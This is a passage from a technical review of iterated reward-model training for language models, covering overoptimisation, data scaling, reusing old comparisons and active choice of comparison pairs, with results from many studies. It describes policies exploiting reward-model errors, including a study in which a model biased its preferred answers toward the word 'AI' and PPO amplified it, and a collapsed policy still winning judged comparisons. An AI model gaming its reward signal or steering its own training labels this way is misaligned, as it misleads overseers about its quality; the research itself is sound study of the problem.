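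Some of the gap between score and quality is regression to the mean. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero with equal variance, a response that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. With this kind of noise, expected quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. The decline after the peak must come from other errors, such as the invented citations, which are rare in the data but large when they occur.

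More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons did no better than training for one, but using four times as many comparisons did substantially better.

The same curve appears in *direct alignment* methods, which train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods' win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

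Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, no policy can gain more than

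$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

A method that compares every pair in a chosen set of responses comes within a constant factor of this. The formula implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. If $p=1$, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling on the gain by 11%. The square root of the logarithm fitted the effect of data better than a linear or square-root law in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

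This discouragingly small gain from labelling applies to one offline round. In the model, the pairs are fixed before anyone knows which responses are good, and nothing learned about one response carries over to another. Repeated rounds rely on what the model leaves out, because a policy that has learned from the first comparisons writes responses that the starting policy would almost never have written, and people can then compare those.

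### What to keep from earlier rounds

After a few rounds, a developer has several batches of comparisons, several reward models and several policies, and has to decide what to do with the old ones.

Old comparisons can be worth discarding because they rank behaviour the policy no longer produces, and a small network has to compromise between fitting them and fitting the new ones. The 2017 Atari system kept only the latest 3,000 comparisons for this reason. But people's old preferences are usually still true, and new comparisons may not cover them. If every response from the current policy is polite, comparisons between those responses provide no evidence that politeness matters, so a reward model fitted only to the newest batch might fail to penalise rudeness.

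Refitting the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far takes more computation than fitting it only to the newest batch. With $n$ new comparisons per round and one pass over the data in each round, $k$ rounds of refitting process $n(1+2+\dots+k)$ comparisons, which is 10,000 for four rounds of 1,000. Fitting only the newest batch processes 4,000. A compromise is to train on a fixed-size sample drawn from all the batches.

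The reward model can start each round of retraining from its last weights or from the original pretrained network. Continuing from the last weights takes less compute and suits systems where new labels arrive continually, but a network that has made many passes over the old comparisons may have memorised them. Restarting from the pretrained network treats old and new comparisons alike. The studies below use one method or the other without comparing them, so the choice still depends on compute and convenience.

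The system can also use old reward models by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights into a single network. Taking the lowest score is meant to protect against responses that only some of the models score too highly. However, each model's scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. These constants are harmless when scores are averaged, but they can determine which model's score is lowest, so the models need a common zero point before the system takes the minimum.

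### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared most of these options in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 chatbot instructions from the public AlpacaFarm set. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better response. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. Every new reward model started from the same pretrained checkpoint with a fresh scoring head. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm, under a very weak KL penalty. Nearly every configuration ran with eight random seeds.

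With one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy reached about 200 nats. By the fourth round, if the policy restarted from the reference policy each time, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL, however Wolf and colleagues combined the comparisons. Pooling all the comparisons worked best, with the clearest lead between 50 and 200 nats. Using a fixed-size sample from all rounds worked slightly better than using the newest batch alone. Making sure that each instruction appeared exactly once in the sample made little difference.

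The fourth reward model in the newest-only runs was trained on 1,000 comparisons, the same number as the first, so its advantage must come from fresher comparisons. This is the study's strongest evidence for collecting comparisons in rounds, although this was the only configuration run with four seeds instead of eight. Pooling seems to help mostly by providing more comparisons. Mixing in older comparisons helped only a little when the dataset size was fixed, while the pooled archive, which was four times as large by the end, helped much more.

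Gains shrank after about three rounds for most methods, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Average scores did not show the whole problem, because two sets of scores can have the same average and still disagree about the best responses. Wolf and colleagues therefore put the reward model's scores and the gold scores on the same scale and compared their full distributions. The distributions came closer together as a policy moved towards the behaviour in the latest comparisons, and separated again as it moved beyond that behaviour. This separation occurred in every round and was fastest in the first. Each retraining extended the region where the reward model was reliable, but the policy could still leave that region.

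Further rounds of retraining are not guaranteed to converge. Ideally, they would reach a reward model that stays the same when it is refitted to comparisons of the responses it has led the policy to write. A theorem on repeated retraining shows that the process approaches such a model at a steady rate if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum) and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Wolf and colleagues note that reinforcement learning generally violates the last condition, since a slightly different reward can lead to a very different policy. Neural networks don't normally have a strongly convex loss either.

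Combining the reward models from different rounds was less useful than pooling their comparisons. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging scores or weights did about as well as using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both worked much better, and by the fourth round their results were close to those of pooling. Each model in these ensembles was fitted to a different batch of comparisons, whereas every network in the 2017 ensemble was trained on data from the same archive.

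### Where the policy starts

A new reward model can correct an old error only if the policy is still able to change its behaviour. Wolf and colleagues compared three starting points for each round: the reference policy, the last trained policy, and a blend of the last trained policy's weights with the weights it had started from,

$$\pi_k^{\text{init}} = (1-\eta)\,\pi_{k-1}^{\text{init}} + \eta\,\pi_{k-1}.$$

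Setting $\eta=1$ gives the last trained policy. Each round's KL penalty measured distance from that round's starting policy, so without a restart the distance from the reference policy could grow from round to round.

Restarting from the reference policy was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the last round's weights overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Runs with the same sampling of comparisons improved every round if the policy restarted, so the data did not cause the failure. Long optimisation had made the continuing policies' responses less varied, which leaves reinforcement learning with few alternatives to reinforce. Blending gave steady improvement on average and benefited from the larger reward model, but the seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

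Restarting the policy from the same point each round discards good training along with bad and limits the policy to what it can learn in one round. Wolf and colleagues suggest that blending might overtake restarting after more rounds, but four rounds were too few to find out.

### How far the small models generalise

The main reason for caution is that each round supplied only 1,000 comparisons, while Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. That threshold may differ for other networks and gold models. But if a similar threshold applied here, only the pooled archive would have passed it, and pooling would show a larger benefit than it would for a developer who collects 50,000 comparisons a round. Pooling could help much less in other settings, particularly if old labels are noisy or people's standards have changed, neither of which a fixed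 gold model can represent.

Increasing the reward model from 70 to 160 million parameters was enough to change the conclusion about ensembles, so the ranking of methods may not hold for reward models a hundred times larger. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models reached higher gold scores, which might let gains continue past three rounds. Policy size seems to matter less, since in their comparison the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

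### Reweighting old comparisons

New comparisons cost money, and Ackermann and colleagues try to do without them. Their method refits the reward model to the original comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. If $A_i$ is the preferred response to prompt $x_i$ and $B_i$ the rejected one, the loss is

$$L_w(\theta) = -\sum_i w_i \log\sigma\big(R_\theta(x_i,A_i)-R_\theta(x_i,B_i)\big), \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi_k(A_i\mid x_i)\,\pi_k(B_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(A_i\mid x_i)\,\pi_0(B_i\mid x_i)},$$

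where $\pi_0$ wrote the responses and $\pi_k$ is the current policy. If the current policy is three times as likely as the old one to write $A_i$ and twice as likely to write $B_i$, the pair gets a weight of 6. The labels need no adjustment, because a person's preference between two given responses doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. On average, the weighted loss over old pairs equals the ordinary loss over pairs from the current policy.

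Ackermann and colleagues prove that with $N$ comparisons, the refitted model's expected loss on the current policy's pairs exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $W$ is the largest weight, $C$ is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily the network can fit random labels. The bound shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, but doubling $W$ means that the second term needs four times as many comparisons to stay the same.

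For language models, $W$ is enormous. A policy that is 1.32 times as likely to write each of 50 tokens is about a million times as likely to write the whole response, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of $10^{12}$. Because a handful of pairs would determine the fit, the language-model experiments use the weights raised to the power 0.001, which turns $10^{12}$ into 1.03. This keeps the fit stable, but the modified weights are nearly equal and the theorem no longer applies to them.

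On a Reddit summarisation task with 278,496 pairs labelled by an 8-billion-parameter gold model, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. With two reweighted refits of the reward model during training, it won 73.6% of the time, averaged over three seeds. Refitting raised a 6.9-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 64.9% to 79.8% in a single run. Gains on a chatbot task were only about three or four points. The refits made training about 19% longer.

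It is much less clear how much of this comes from the weights, because after each refit the method also moves the anchor of the KL penalty from the reference policy to the latest policy. Ackermann and colleagues tested the parts separately, and the table shows the results from single runs of the 1-billion-parameter policy.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, with its value estimates and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
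| PPO, with the KL anchor moved to the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, one reweighted refit | 68.6% |
| Full method, two reweighted refits | 71.7% |

Moving the anchor without changing the reward model produced most of the gain. The remaining one to four points are comparable to the variation between seeds in the main experiment. Raising the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03, which makes the weights less equal, produced no consistent trend. A refit with equal weights would show whether the weighting matters or whether a second reward model with slightly different errors is enough to produce the remaining gain.

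Moving the anchor also means continuing from the last policy, which failed badly for Wolf and colleagues. The state of the policy may explain the different results, since their continuing policies had already overoptimised, while the PPO policies here had mostly stopped improving.

Reweighting can emphasise the old comparisons that resemble current behaviour, but it can't add information that those comparisons lack. For example, if none of the old responses contains an invented citation, no choice of exponent will show how people judge one. Reweighting also requires the old policy's probability for every response, so it can't be used with many public datasets.

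### Updating the reward model without new labels

Two systems from 2026 use the current policy's responses, but the reward model supplies the labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, which updates the reward model at every training step. R2M treats the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as the winner and loser of a comparison. It also feeds the policy's hidden states, the internal activations from which it predicts the next token, into the reward model's scoring layer. R2M trains only that layer and the part that processes the hidden states, which keeps the computation low.

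On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses against a fixed competitor's, R2M raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's length-adjusted win rate from 28.4% to 34.5%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%, so the hidden states seem to carry useful information. Self-made labels alone were unreliable, since updating only the scoring layer, without hidden states, helped on AlpacaEval but lowered the win rate on summarisation from 75.3% to 66.9%.

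*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) found a similar weakness. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses barely changed the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks, which went from 76.0% to 76.1%. Such a pair trains the model to score the two responses further apart even if they are equally good. The paper's system, SAVE, learns to predict the average score for each prompt, ignores responses that score close to it, and pushes the scores of the others further above or below it. SAVE raised accuracy to 77.3%, compared with 76.4% for further training on existing comparisons. With the policy frozen, SAVE reached 76.5%, so responses from a changing policy were more useful.

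The policies also improved slightly. Training with SAVE raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 51.7% to 53.3%, and a fresh policy trained on the finished reward model reached 54.2%. R2M reached 52.0% in the same test. Huang and colleagues report a much larger gain, but with different models and a different competitor.

As with the self-made labels in *SURF*, neither system can learn a preference that the reward model lacks. If the reward model rates invented citations highly, both systems will record responses that contain them as winners. The evidence comes from automatic judges and from policies of at most 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that these updates can replace fresh human comparisons.

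### When further rounds dilute a bias

Fresh comparisons can also miss a fault, because they reveal it only when one response has it and the other doesn't. For example, in *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs only the preferred answer contained the word, and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. A survey of people gave similar figures, 36% and 1.3%. The reward model learned to favour the word as well as the quality, and PPO raised the share of answers containing it from 19% to nearly 100%.

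Hahm and colleagues then ran five rounds, pooling all comparisons and restarting the policy each time. The second and third rounds amplified the bias about as much as the first. The fourth amplified it more slowly, and the fifth largely suppressed it. By then, most new pairs contained the word on both sides, so they did not train the reward model to favour it, and they diluted the older pairs that did. The archive had grown from 5,120 pairs to 15,360. If none of the added pairs had the word only in the winner, the share of such pairs would have fallen from 41% to about 14%.

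The fix also slowed the improvement in answer quality in the fifth round. The word and quality were correlated in this model's answers, so a reward model that stopped favouring the word also rewarded quality less. Even a reward model with no bias towards the word would not have solved the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four independent reward models that preferred answers without the word when the content was otherwise similar. Best-of-$n$ sampling still increased the bias, because the model's best answers were the ones that contained the word. They built this correlation in deliberately, and whether ordinary training produces one as strong is an open question.

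## Which pairs should people compare, and how much labelling does a good choice save?

A labeller's answer teaches a reward model little if the model could already predict it. Sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 possible pairs, and a labeller normally sees only one of them, so a system that picks its pairs well might need far fewer labels. The simplest rule is to pick at random. Other rules use the reward model's uncertainty, and estimates of the labelling they save range from none to nine-tenths.

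### Five responses and four reward models

Suppose a policy has generated five responses to a prompt, and an ensemble of four reward models has scored them. All four fit the earlier comparisons equally well, so each has a 25% chance of being the right one.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
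| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Random choice shows each of the ten possible pairs with equal probability. The disagreement rule, also known as infomax, looks at how far the models' predictions differ. If model $m$ gives the first response in a pair a probability $p_m$ of winning, and $\bar p$ is the average over all $M$ models, the rule picks the pair with the greatest variance:

$$V = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2.$$

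Here it picks D and E. Two models give D a 73% chance of winning and the other two give it 27%, for a variance of 0.053. The predictions for A and B are 62% and 38%, for a variance of only 0.015.

Expected information gain is the amount by which an answer would, on average, reduce uncertainty about which model is right. It uses the entropy $H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome:

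$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m).$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is when we don't know which model is right. The second term, which is subtracted, measures the unpredictability that would remain if we did know, because people's answers are noisy. This rule picks A and C. Three models give A a 98% chance of winning and model 4 gives it 50%, so a vote for C would raise the probability of model 4 from 25% to 90%. The expected gain from this comparison is 0.23 bits. The expected gain from comparing D and E is 0.16 bits, where a vote for D would only raise the combined probability of models 1 and 3 from 50% to 73%.

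Neither rule depends on how the scores will be used. If the system will reply with the response that has the highest average score, the choice is between A and B, which are tied at 8. Comparing D and E leaves A and B exactly tied, because a vote for D supports one model that favours A and one that favours B. The label therefore doesn't help with this prompt, but it may help with others if the difference between D and E also separates good responses to those prompts.

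Double Thompson sampling, a rule from the theory of dueling bandits, compares only responses that might be best. It draws a reward model at random and takes the response that model scores highest, then repeats this until it gets a different response to compare with the first. Models 1 and 2 score A highest and models 3 and 4 score B highest, so the rule always compares A with B. That pair ranks only fourth of ten on both disagreement and information gain.

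Some rules need no ensemble. One rule picks the pair whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. In this example, it rates the pair A and B the same as the pair D and E, because both are tied on average. It can also keep picking pairs on which people will always disagree. Another rule picks the pair with the largest predicted gap, such as A and D. All four models already give A at least a 99.9% chance of beating D, so the answer would barely change the reward model.

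The problem with D and E also occurs in robot control. According to *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), selection rules often choose clips of behaviour that the current policy rarely produces. Labels for those clips may improve the reward model overall but contribute little to training the policy. The paper proposes choosing queries from the current policy's behaviour and accepting a less accurate reward model elsewhere.

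### A tenfold saving with a fixed language model

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these rules on a language model. The policy was Gemini Nano, a small Google model, with fixed weights. It generated 100 responses to each prompt, the rule picked two, and a simulator chose between them. The simulator was a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on human comparisons, and it was about 75% accurate on held-out human labels. It sampled its answers from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it gave the same answer to the same pair twice only about 62% of the time.

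After every 32 answers, the learner updated its own reward model on samples from the latest 3,200 comparisons. This reward model was a small network that took the activations of Nano's last layer as input. The rules that need an ensemble used ten such networks. In the test, the reward model picked the best of 100 responses to each new prompt, and the simulator compared that pick with an ordinary response from Nano.

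Double Thompson sampling did best on average over five runs. It needed about 3,000 comparisons to reach the level that random pairs reached with 30,000. The disagreement rule improved quickly at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept choosing pairs that gave information about rewards, whether or not that information helped to find good responses.

A rule that favoured high-scoring responses under a single reward model also performed much worse. On one prompt that illustrates why, the simulator preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time, but after 40,000 comparisons the single reward model still ranked the second higher. The ensemble was also wrong at times, but its range of uncertainty always included the right order, and it eventually ranked them correctly.

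Double Thompson sampling has a large advantage in this test because it ignores mediocre responses. A fixed model's 100 responses will include many of these, and the score depended only on finding the best one. In ordinary RLHF the policy also changes, and training makes poor responses rarer whichever pairs people compare.

### Offline, periodic and online collection on the same model

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, ran the experiment with a policy that learns. The team is from Google DeepMind and overlaps with the 2024 one. They started from a supervised fine-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and had 200,000 training prompts. The simulator was again a larger reward model, this time built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. They measured performance as the average probability, over 1,000 held-out prompts, that the simulator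 preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's.

The team compared four ways of collecting labels, all in batches of 64.

| Version | Source of the responses | Updates | Pair shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Reward model first, then policy, once each | Two random responses |
| Periodic | Latest policy, replaced every 25,600 labels | Both retrained from their starting points, with all labels so far | Two random responses |
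| Online | Current policy | Both adjusted after every 64 labels | Two random responses out of 16 |
| Online with chosen pairs | Current policy | Both adjusted after every 64 labels | The two out of 16 with the greatest disagreement |

In the online versions, the system first adjusts the reward model to the new answers. It then scores responses with the adjusted model and updates the policy. For a response $Y$ paired with $Y'$, the learning signal is

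$$s(Y) = P(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac12 + \epsilon,$$

where $P$ is the reward model's prediction and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. A positive signal makes $Y$ more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. A penalty also holds the policy close to a moving average of its own recent weights, where most RLHF systems hold it close to the reference policy.

Without the constant, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, online training improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and returning to an earlier checkpoint avoided it, but both gave worse results than adding the nudge. If $Y$ has a 60% chance of winning, the two responses get signals of $+0.10$ and $-0.10$ without the nudge. With an illustrative $\epsilon=0.02$, they get $+0.12$ and $-0.08$. A likely reason this helps is that making a response less likely shifts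 probability to everything else the model could write, including nonsense, while making a response more likely keeps the policy close to text it already produces.

The fourth version adds 100 small output heads to the reward model to measure disagreement. Each head combines a trainable network with a fixed random one. Training can cancel out the random network's effect for responses like those already compared, but not for unfamiliar ones, so the heads should disagree most where labels are scarce. All the heads share one language model and together add less than 5% to its parameters.

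This rule saves labelling by avoiding uninformative comparisons. For example, one prompt asks whether a comment about water intake is positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least disagreement is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a person's choice between them would be almost meaningless. The pair with the most disagreement is "positive" and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the fourth version matched what offline collection achieved with 200,000. This tenfold saving comes from both online updating and the choice of pairs. Online updating with random pairs did much better than offline collection, and choosing the pairs improved the results further. Asghari and colleagues plot win rate against labels for the separate steps, but they don't state how many labels either step saves on its own.

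The comparison between the two online versions is cleaner. Both use the same policy updates, and the fourth version differs only in its choice of pairs and its output heads. It replaces the reward model's linear head with a small network, but that change did not improve the other versions.

The online version differs from the offline one in more than the timing of the labels, so some of its advantage may come from the other changes. The offline version trains its policy on random pairs of responses. The online version also uses the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, updates on an extra batch of unlabelled prompts each time, and has the nudge. Periodic collection keeps the offline training recipe and replaces only the policy that writes the responses. It did much better than offline collection, which is good evidence that fresh responses help in themselves. Shorter periods work better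 but take more computation, because each one means training both models again.

Choosing pairs by disagreement won here, although it fell behind double Thompson sampling in 2024. The four versions did not include double Thompson sampling, so the two rules have not been compared on a changing policy. Disagreement may waste fewer labels when the candidates are 16 responses from an improving policy, because fewer of them resemble D and E.

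The paper's most striking number, a thousandfold saving, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to the win rates of the offline version and the version with chosen pairs, where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each. On these curves, a million labels with chosen pairs give the same win rate as a billion offline labels. The saving grows as $n$ to the power $b_{\text{chosen}}/b_{\text{offline}}-1$, so going from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million requires the first exponent to be roughly twice the second. A small error in either exponent becomes a large error in the projected saving. The offline curve also extends to 5,000 times as many labels as anyone collected, and nothing guarantees that it keeps its shape.

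The tenfold saving was measured with the same simulator supplying the labels and judging the results. If the simulator overrates confident or well-formatted answers, a policy that learns to exploit this bias faster will appear to be learning people's preferences faster. The simulator's choices also follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the reward model assumes, but real people's choices may not. The saving is probably real for a labeller of this kind, but its size with people is unknown.

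### Cheaper uncertainty and more varied batches

An ensemble of separate networks multiplies the cost of training, and the cost recurs whenever new answers arrive. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, avoid this by confining what the reward model can learn to a small set of directions. They write its weights as

$$\theta = \theta_* + Az,$$

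where $\theta_*$ is a set of weights from a short initial training run, $A$ is a fixed matrix and $z$ is a list of 200 numbers. Instead of one best $z$, the system keeps a normal distribution over possible values. Each answer shifts and narrows this distribution through a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The system can then draw as many plausible reward models as it likes without training them, and it never has to revisit old comparisons.

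On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 queries each, this method was about five times as fast as training an ensemble of five networks. It predicted held-out preferences at least as well as the ensemble and three other methods. Most of the labels were synthetic. When Zhou and Biyik used crowdsourced labels, none of the methods predicted held-out preferences well, which they attribute to differences between the labellers. The reward models in the main experiments had only two layers of 64 units, and it is unclear whether the method would work for language models.

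Choosing several pairs at once creates another difficulty. If a rule scores every pair separately and takes the top 64, it may send out 64 versions of the same question. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use a method from the statistics of experimental design that also considers how the pairs complement each other. They treat the last layer of the reward model as a linear function of the features that the earlier layers compute. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two responses' features in pair $i$, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the first wins, a batch $S$ provides the information

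$$F(S) = \sum_{i\in S} p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^{\top},$$

and the rule picks the batch for which the determinant of this matrix is largest. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ favours pairs whose outcome is uncertain, and the determinant favours variety. Suppose there are only two features, accuracy and tone, and every pair has even odds. Two pairs that both differ by one unit of accuracy give a determinant of 0, because they provide no information about tone. One pair that differs in accuracy and one that differs in tone give 0.0625.

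Shen and colleagues compared eight methods on responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using larger reward models as labellers. Two versions of the determinant rule ranked responses most accurately and varied least between runs. They worked better with smaller batches and more frequent retraining, which takes little compute here because the reward model is a small network on top of fixed features. Comparing responses to different prompts helped in most cases, even though the tests ranked only responses to the same prompt.

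*RewardUQ* (2026) compares common methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models and finds that the model's size and initialisation matter most for accuracy and calibration. A developer may therefore gain more by starting from a better pretrained model than by replacing an ensemble with a more refined uncertainty method.

### Where random choice does as well

In the 2017 ablations, choosing queries by disagreement sometimes did worse than choosing them at random, and several recent studies find the same for other selection rules. Some of the strongest negative results come from experiments with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a direct alignment method.

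Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, collected fresh pairs from policies of up to 7 billion parameters during DPO training. Their active rule first chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain, measured by the low probability it gave its own sampled responses. From those prompts, itTook the pairs with the largest gap in the policy's implied scores. The rule had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random. When GPT-5-mini supplied the labels for a test of harmlessness, random pairs did better for all three models, with win rates of 85% against 66% for Qwen3-1.7B, 86% against 79% for Llama-3.2-3B and 69% against 65% for Gemma-2B.

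Active choice also took 181 seconds per cycle of querying and training, compared with 9 seconds for random choice. That is a serious slowdown when a program supplies the labels. With human labellers, a few minutes of computing per batch would be well worth a real saving in labels, but the study found none.

The active rule did help preserve benchmark scores when two weaker reward models supplied the labels. Some runs collapsed under random selection, and Gemma-2B lost 10 and 12 percentage points on standard benchmarks, averaged over three runs. Its scores barely changed under the active rule. Win rates can hide this kind of failure. In one Gemma-2B run, every sampled response was empty by step 500, yet the trained policy still won more than 70% of comparisons judged by the labelling model.

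This study is weaker evidence against the methods used at Google DeepMind than its title suggests. Its rule for choosing pairs uses no ensemble and does not measure uncertainty about rewards. From the five responses above, it would pick a pair like A and D, which is a poor choice for training a reward model. The study also tested only one active rule, as Oh and colleagues note.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested rules based on an ensemble in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 language models each wrote a response, a rule picked two of the responses, and a large language model judged them. The team used the labelled pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows improvement over the starting model in percentage points. The policy's score is its average on four benchmarks, and the reward model's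 is its result on RewardBench 2. The team estimates that differences below 0.8 points for the policy and 2 points for the reward model may be noise.

| Selection rule | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Greatest disagreement | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Reversed double Thompson sampling | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest optimistic gap | +12.0 | +33.9 |
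| Always a 32B model against a 0.6B model | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice in both columns. The two rules that did well overall favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. Reversed double Thompson sampling pairs the response that one randomly drawn reward model scores highest with the response that another scores lowest. The largest-optimistic-gap rule picks the pair in which one response could plausibly beat the other by the most. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from these rules, the policy did better than with 60,000 random pairs. The saving was much smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 pairs to do as well as it did with the original dataset.

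The reversal since 2024 may be due to how the labels are used. In the Google DeepMind systems, a label only has to improve the reward model, which then scores many unlabelled responses. DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pair, so a comparison between two excellent responses may resolve an important uncertainty but give the policy little to imitate or avoid. The evaluations also differ, since the reward-model benchmark covers a wide range of errors, while the 2024 experiment depended on finding the best of 100 similar responses.

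Much of the gain from large gaps may come from differences between the 30 models that wrote the responses. If one response comes from a strong model and the other from a weak one, DPO can teach the policy to write more like the strong model. The method in the last row of the table supports this reading. It always pairs the same two models and labels the larger one's response as better without any judge, and it produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model. When the policy being trained writes both responses, as it did for Oh and colleagues, there is no stronger model to copy, even if the gap is large. Savings measured on other models' responses are therefore a poor predictor of savings in the usual cycle.

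There is some favourable evidence for DPO with the policy's own responses. In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) choose prompts as well as responses. They estimate uncertainty with dropout, switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much the output changes. They pick prompts for which the optimistic and pessimistic estimates of the best available response are furthest apart, then compare the most promising response with a randomly chosen one. With GPT-4o-mini as the labeller, the resulting policies generally beat those trained on random prompts and pairs. However, they describe the results as somewhat noisy, and they could not do many repeated runs.

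In Zhou and Biyik's control experiments, information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random choice with all five ways of estimating uncertainty, while disagreement and closeness to 50% each did worse with at least one. The policies trained on the different actively learned reward models still performed about equally well. A more accurate reward model saves labelling only if the extra accuracy improves the policy.

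### Questions that direct a person's attention

Programs supplied nearly all the labels in these studies. A program can weigh every difference between two behaviours at once, but a person watching how close a robot's arm comes to a laptop may not notice that its coffee cup is tilting. The query that the selection rule rates as most informative is then a bad one, because the answer doesn't reflect the difference the query was meant to test.

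Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, choose queries with this in mind. Their robot starts from a person's demonstrations and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance to the laptop. The system uses an earlier method to identify which features the person taught poorly. It keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features, discards its estimates for the poorly taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty then concerns the poorly taught features, so choosing queries by information gain selects trajectories that differ in those features. The system also tells the person which feature to look at before they answer.

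In simulation, resetting the estimates this way gave 13% higher reward than standard active learning after five queries, averaged over 20 configurations, and 30.8% higher in the best case. Twelve people then answered ten queries per task under each of four conditions, with the reset, the explanation, both or neither. Each change significantly improved the learned reward, and the two together helped more. People also found the queries easier and reported a lower workload when they had an explanation.

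However, a person directed to look only at the distance to the laptop gives no information about how to trade that distance off against keeping the cup upright. In the simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first but then made the learned reward worse as more answers came in. Some participants disliked the restriction because they wanted to balance the goals themselves. The experimenters had also told the system which feature was neglected, which a real robot would have to infer. The reward had far fewer parameters than a neural network.

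## How is a policy chosen once the reward model has been retrained?

After retraining the reward model, a developer has to choose which policy to train on its scores, which policies will write the next responses for people to compare, and which of the policies trained so far to keep. The 2017 system used one network for all three roles, but the roles have different requirements. A policy that scores well may write responses too similar to be worth comparing, and the last policy trained may not be the best.

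### The best policy under a KL penalty

If a high score were the only goal, the best language-model policy would always give the one response that the reward model scores highest. That would remove all variety and put the most trust in the scores most likely to be inflated. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty. For a single prompt, the objective is

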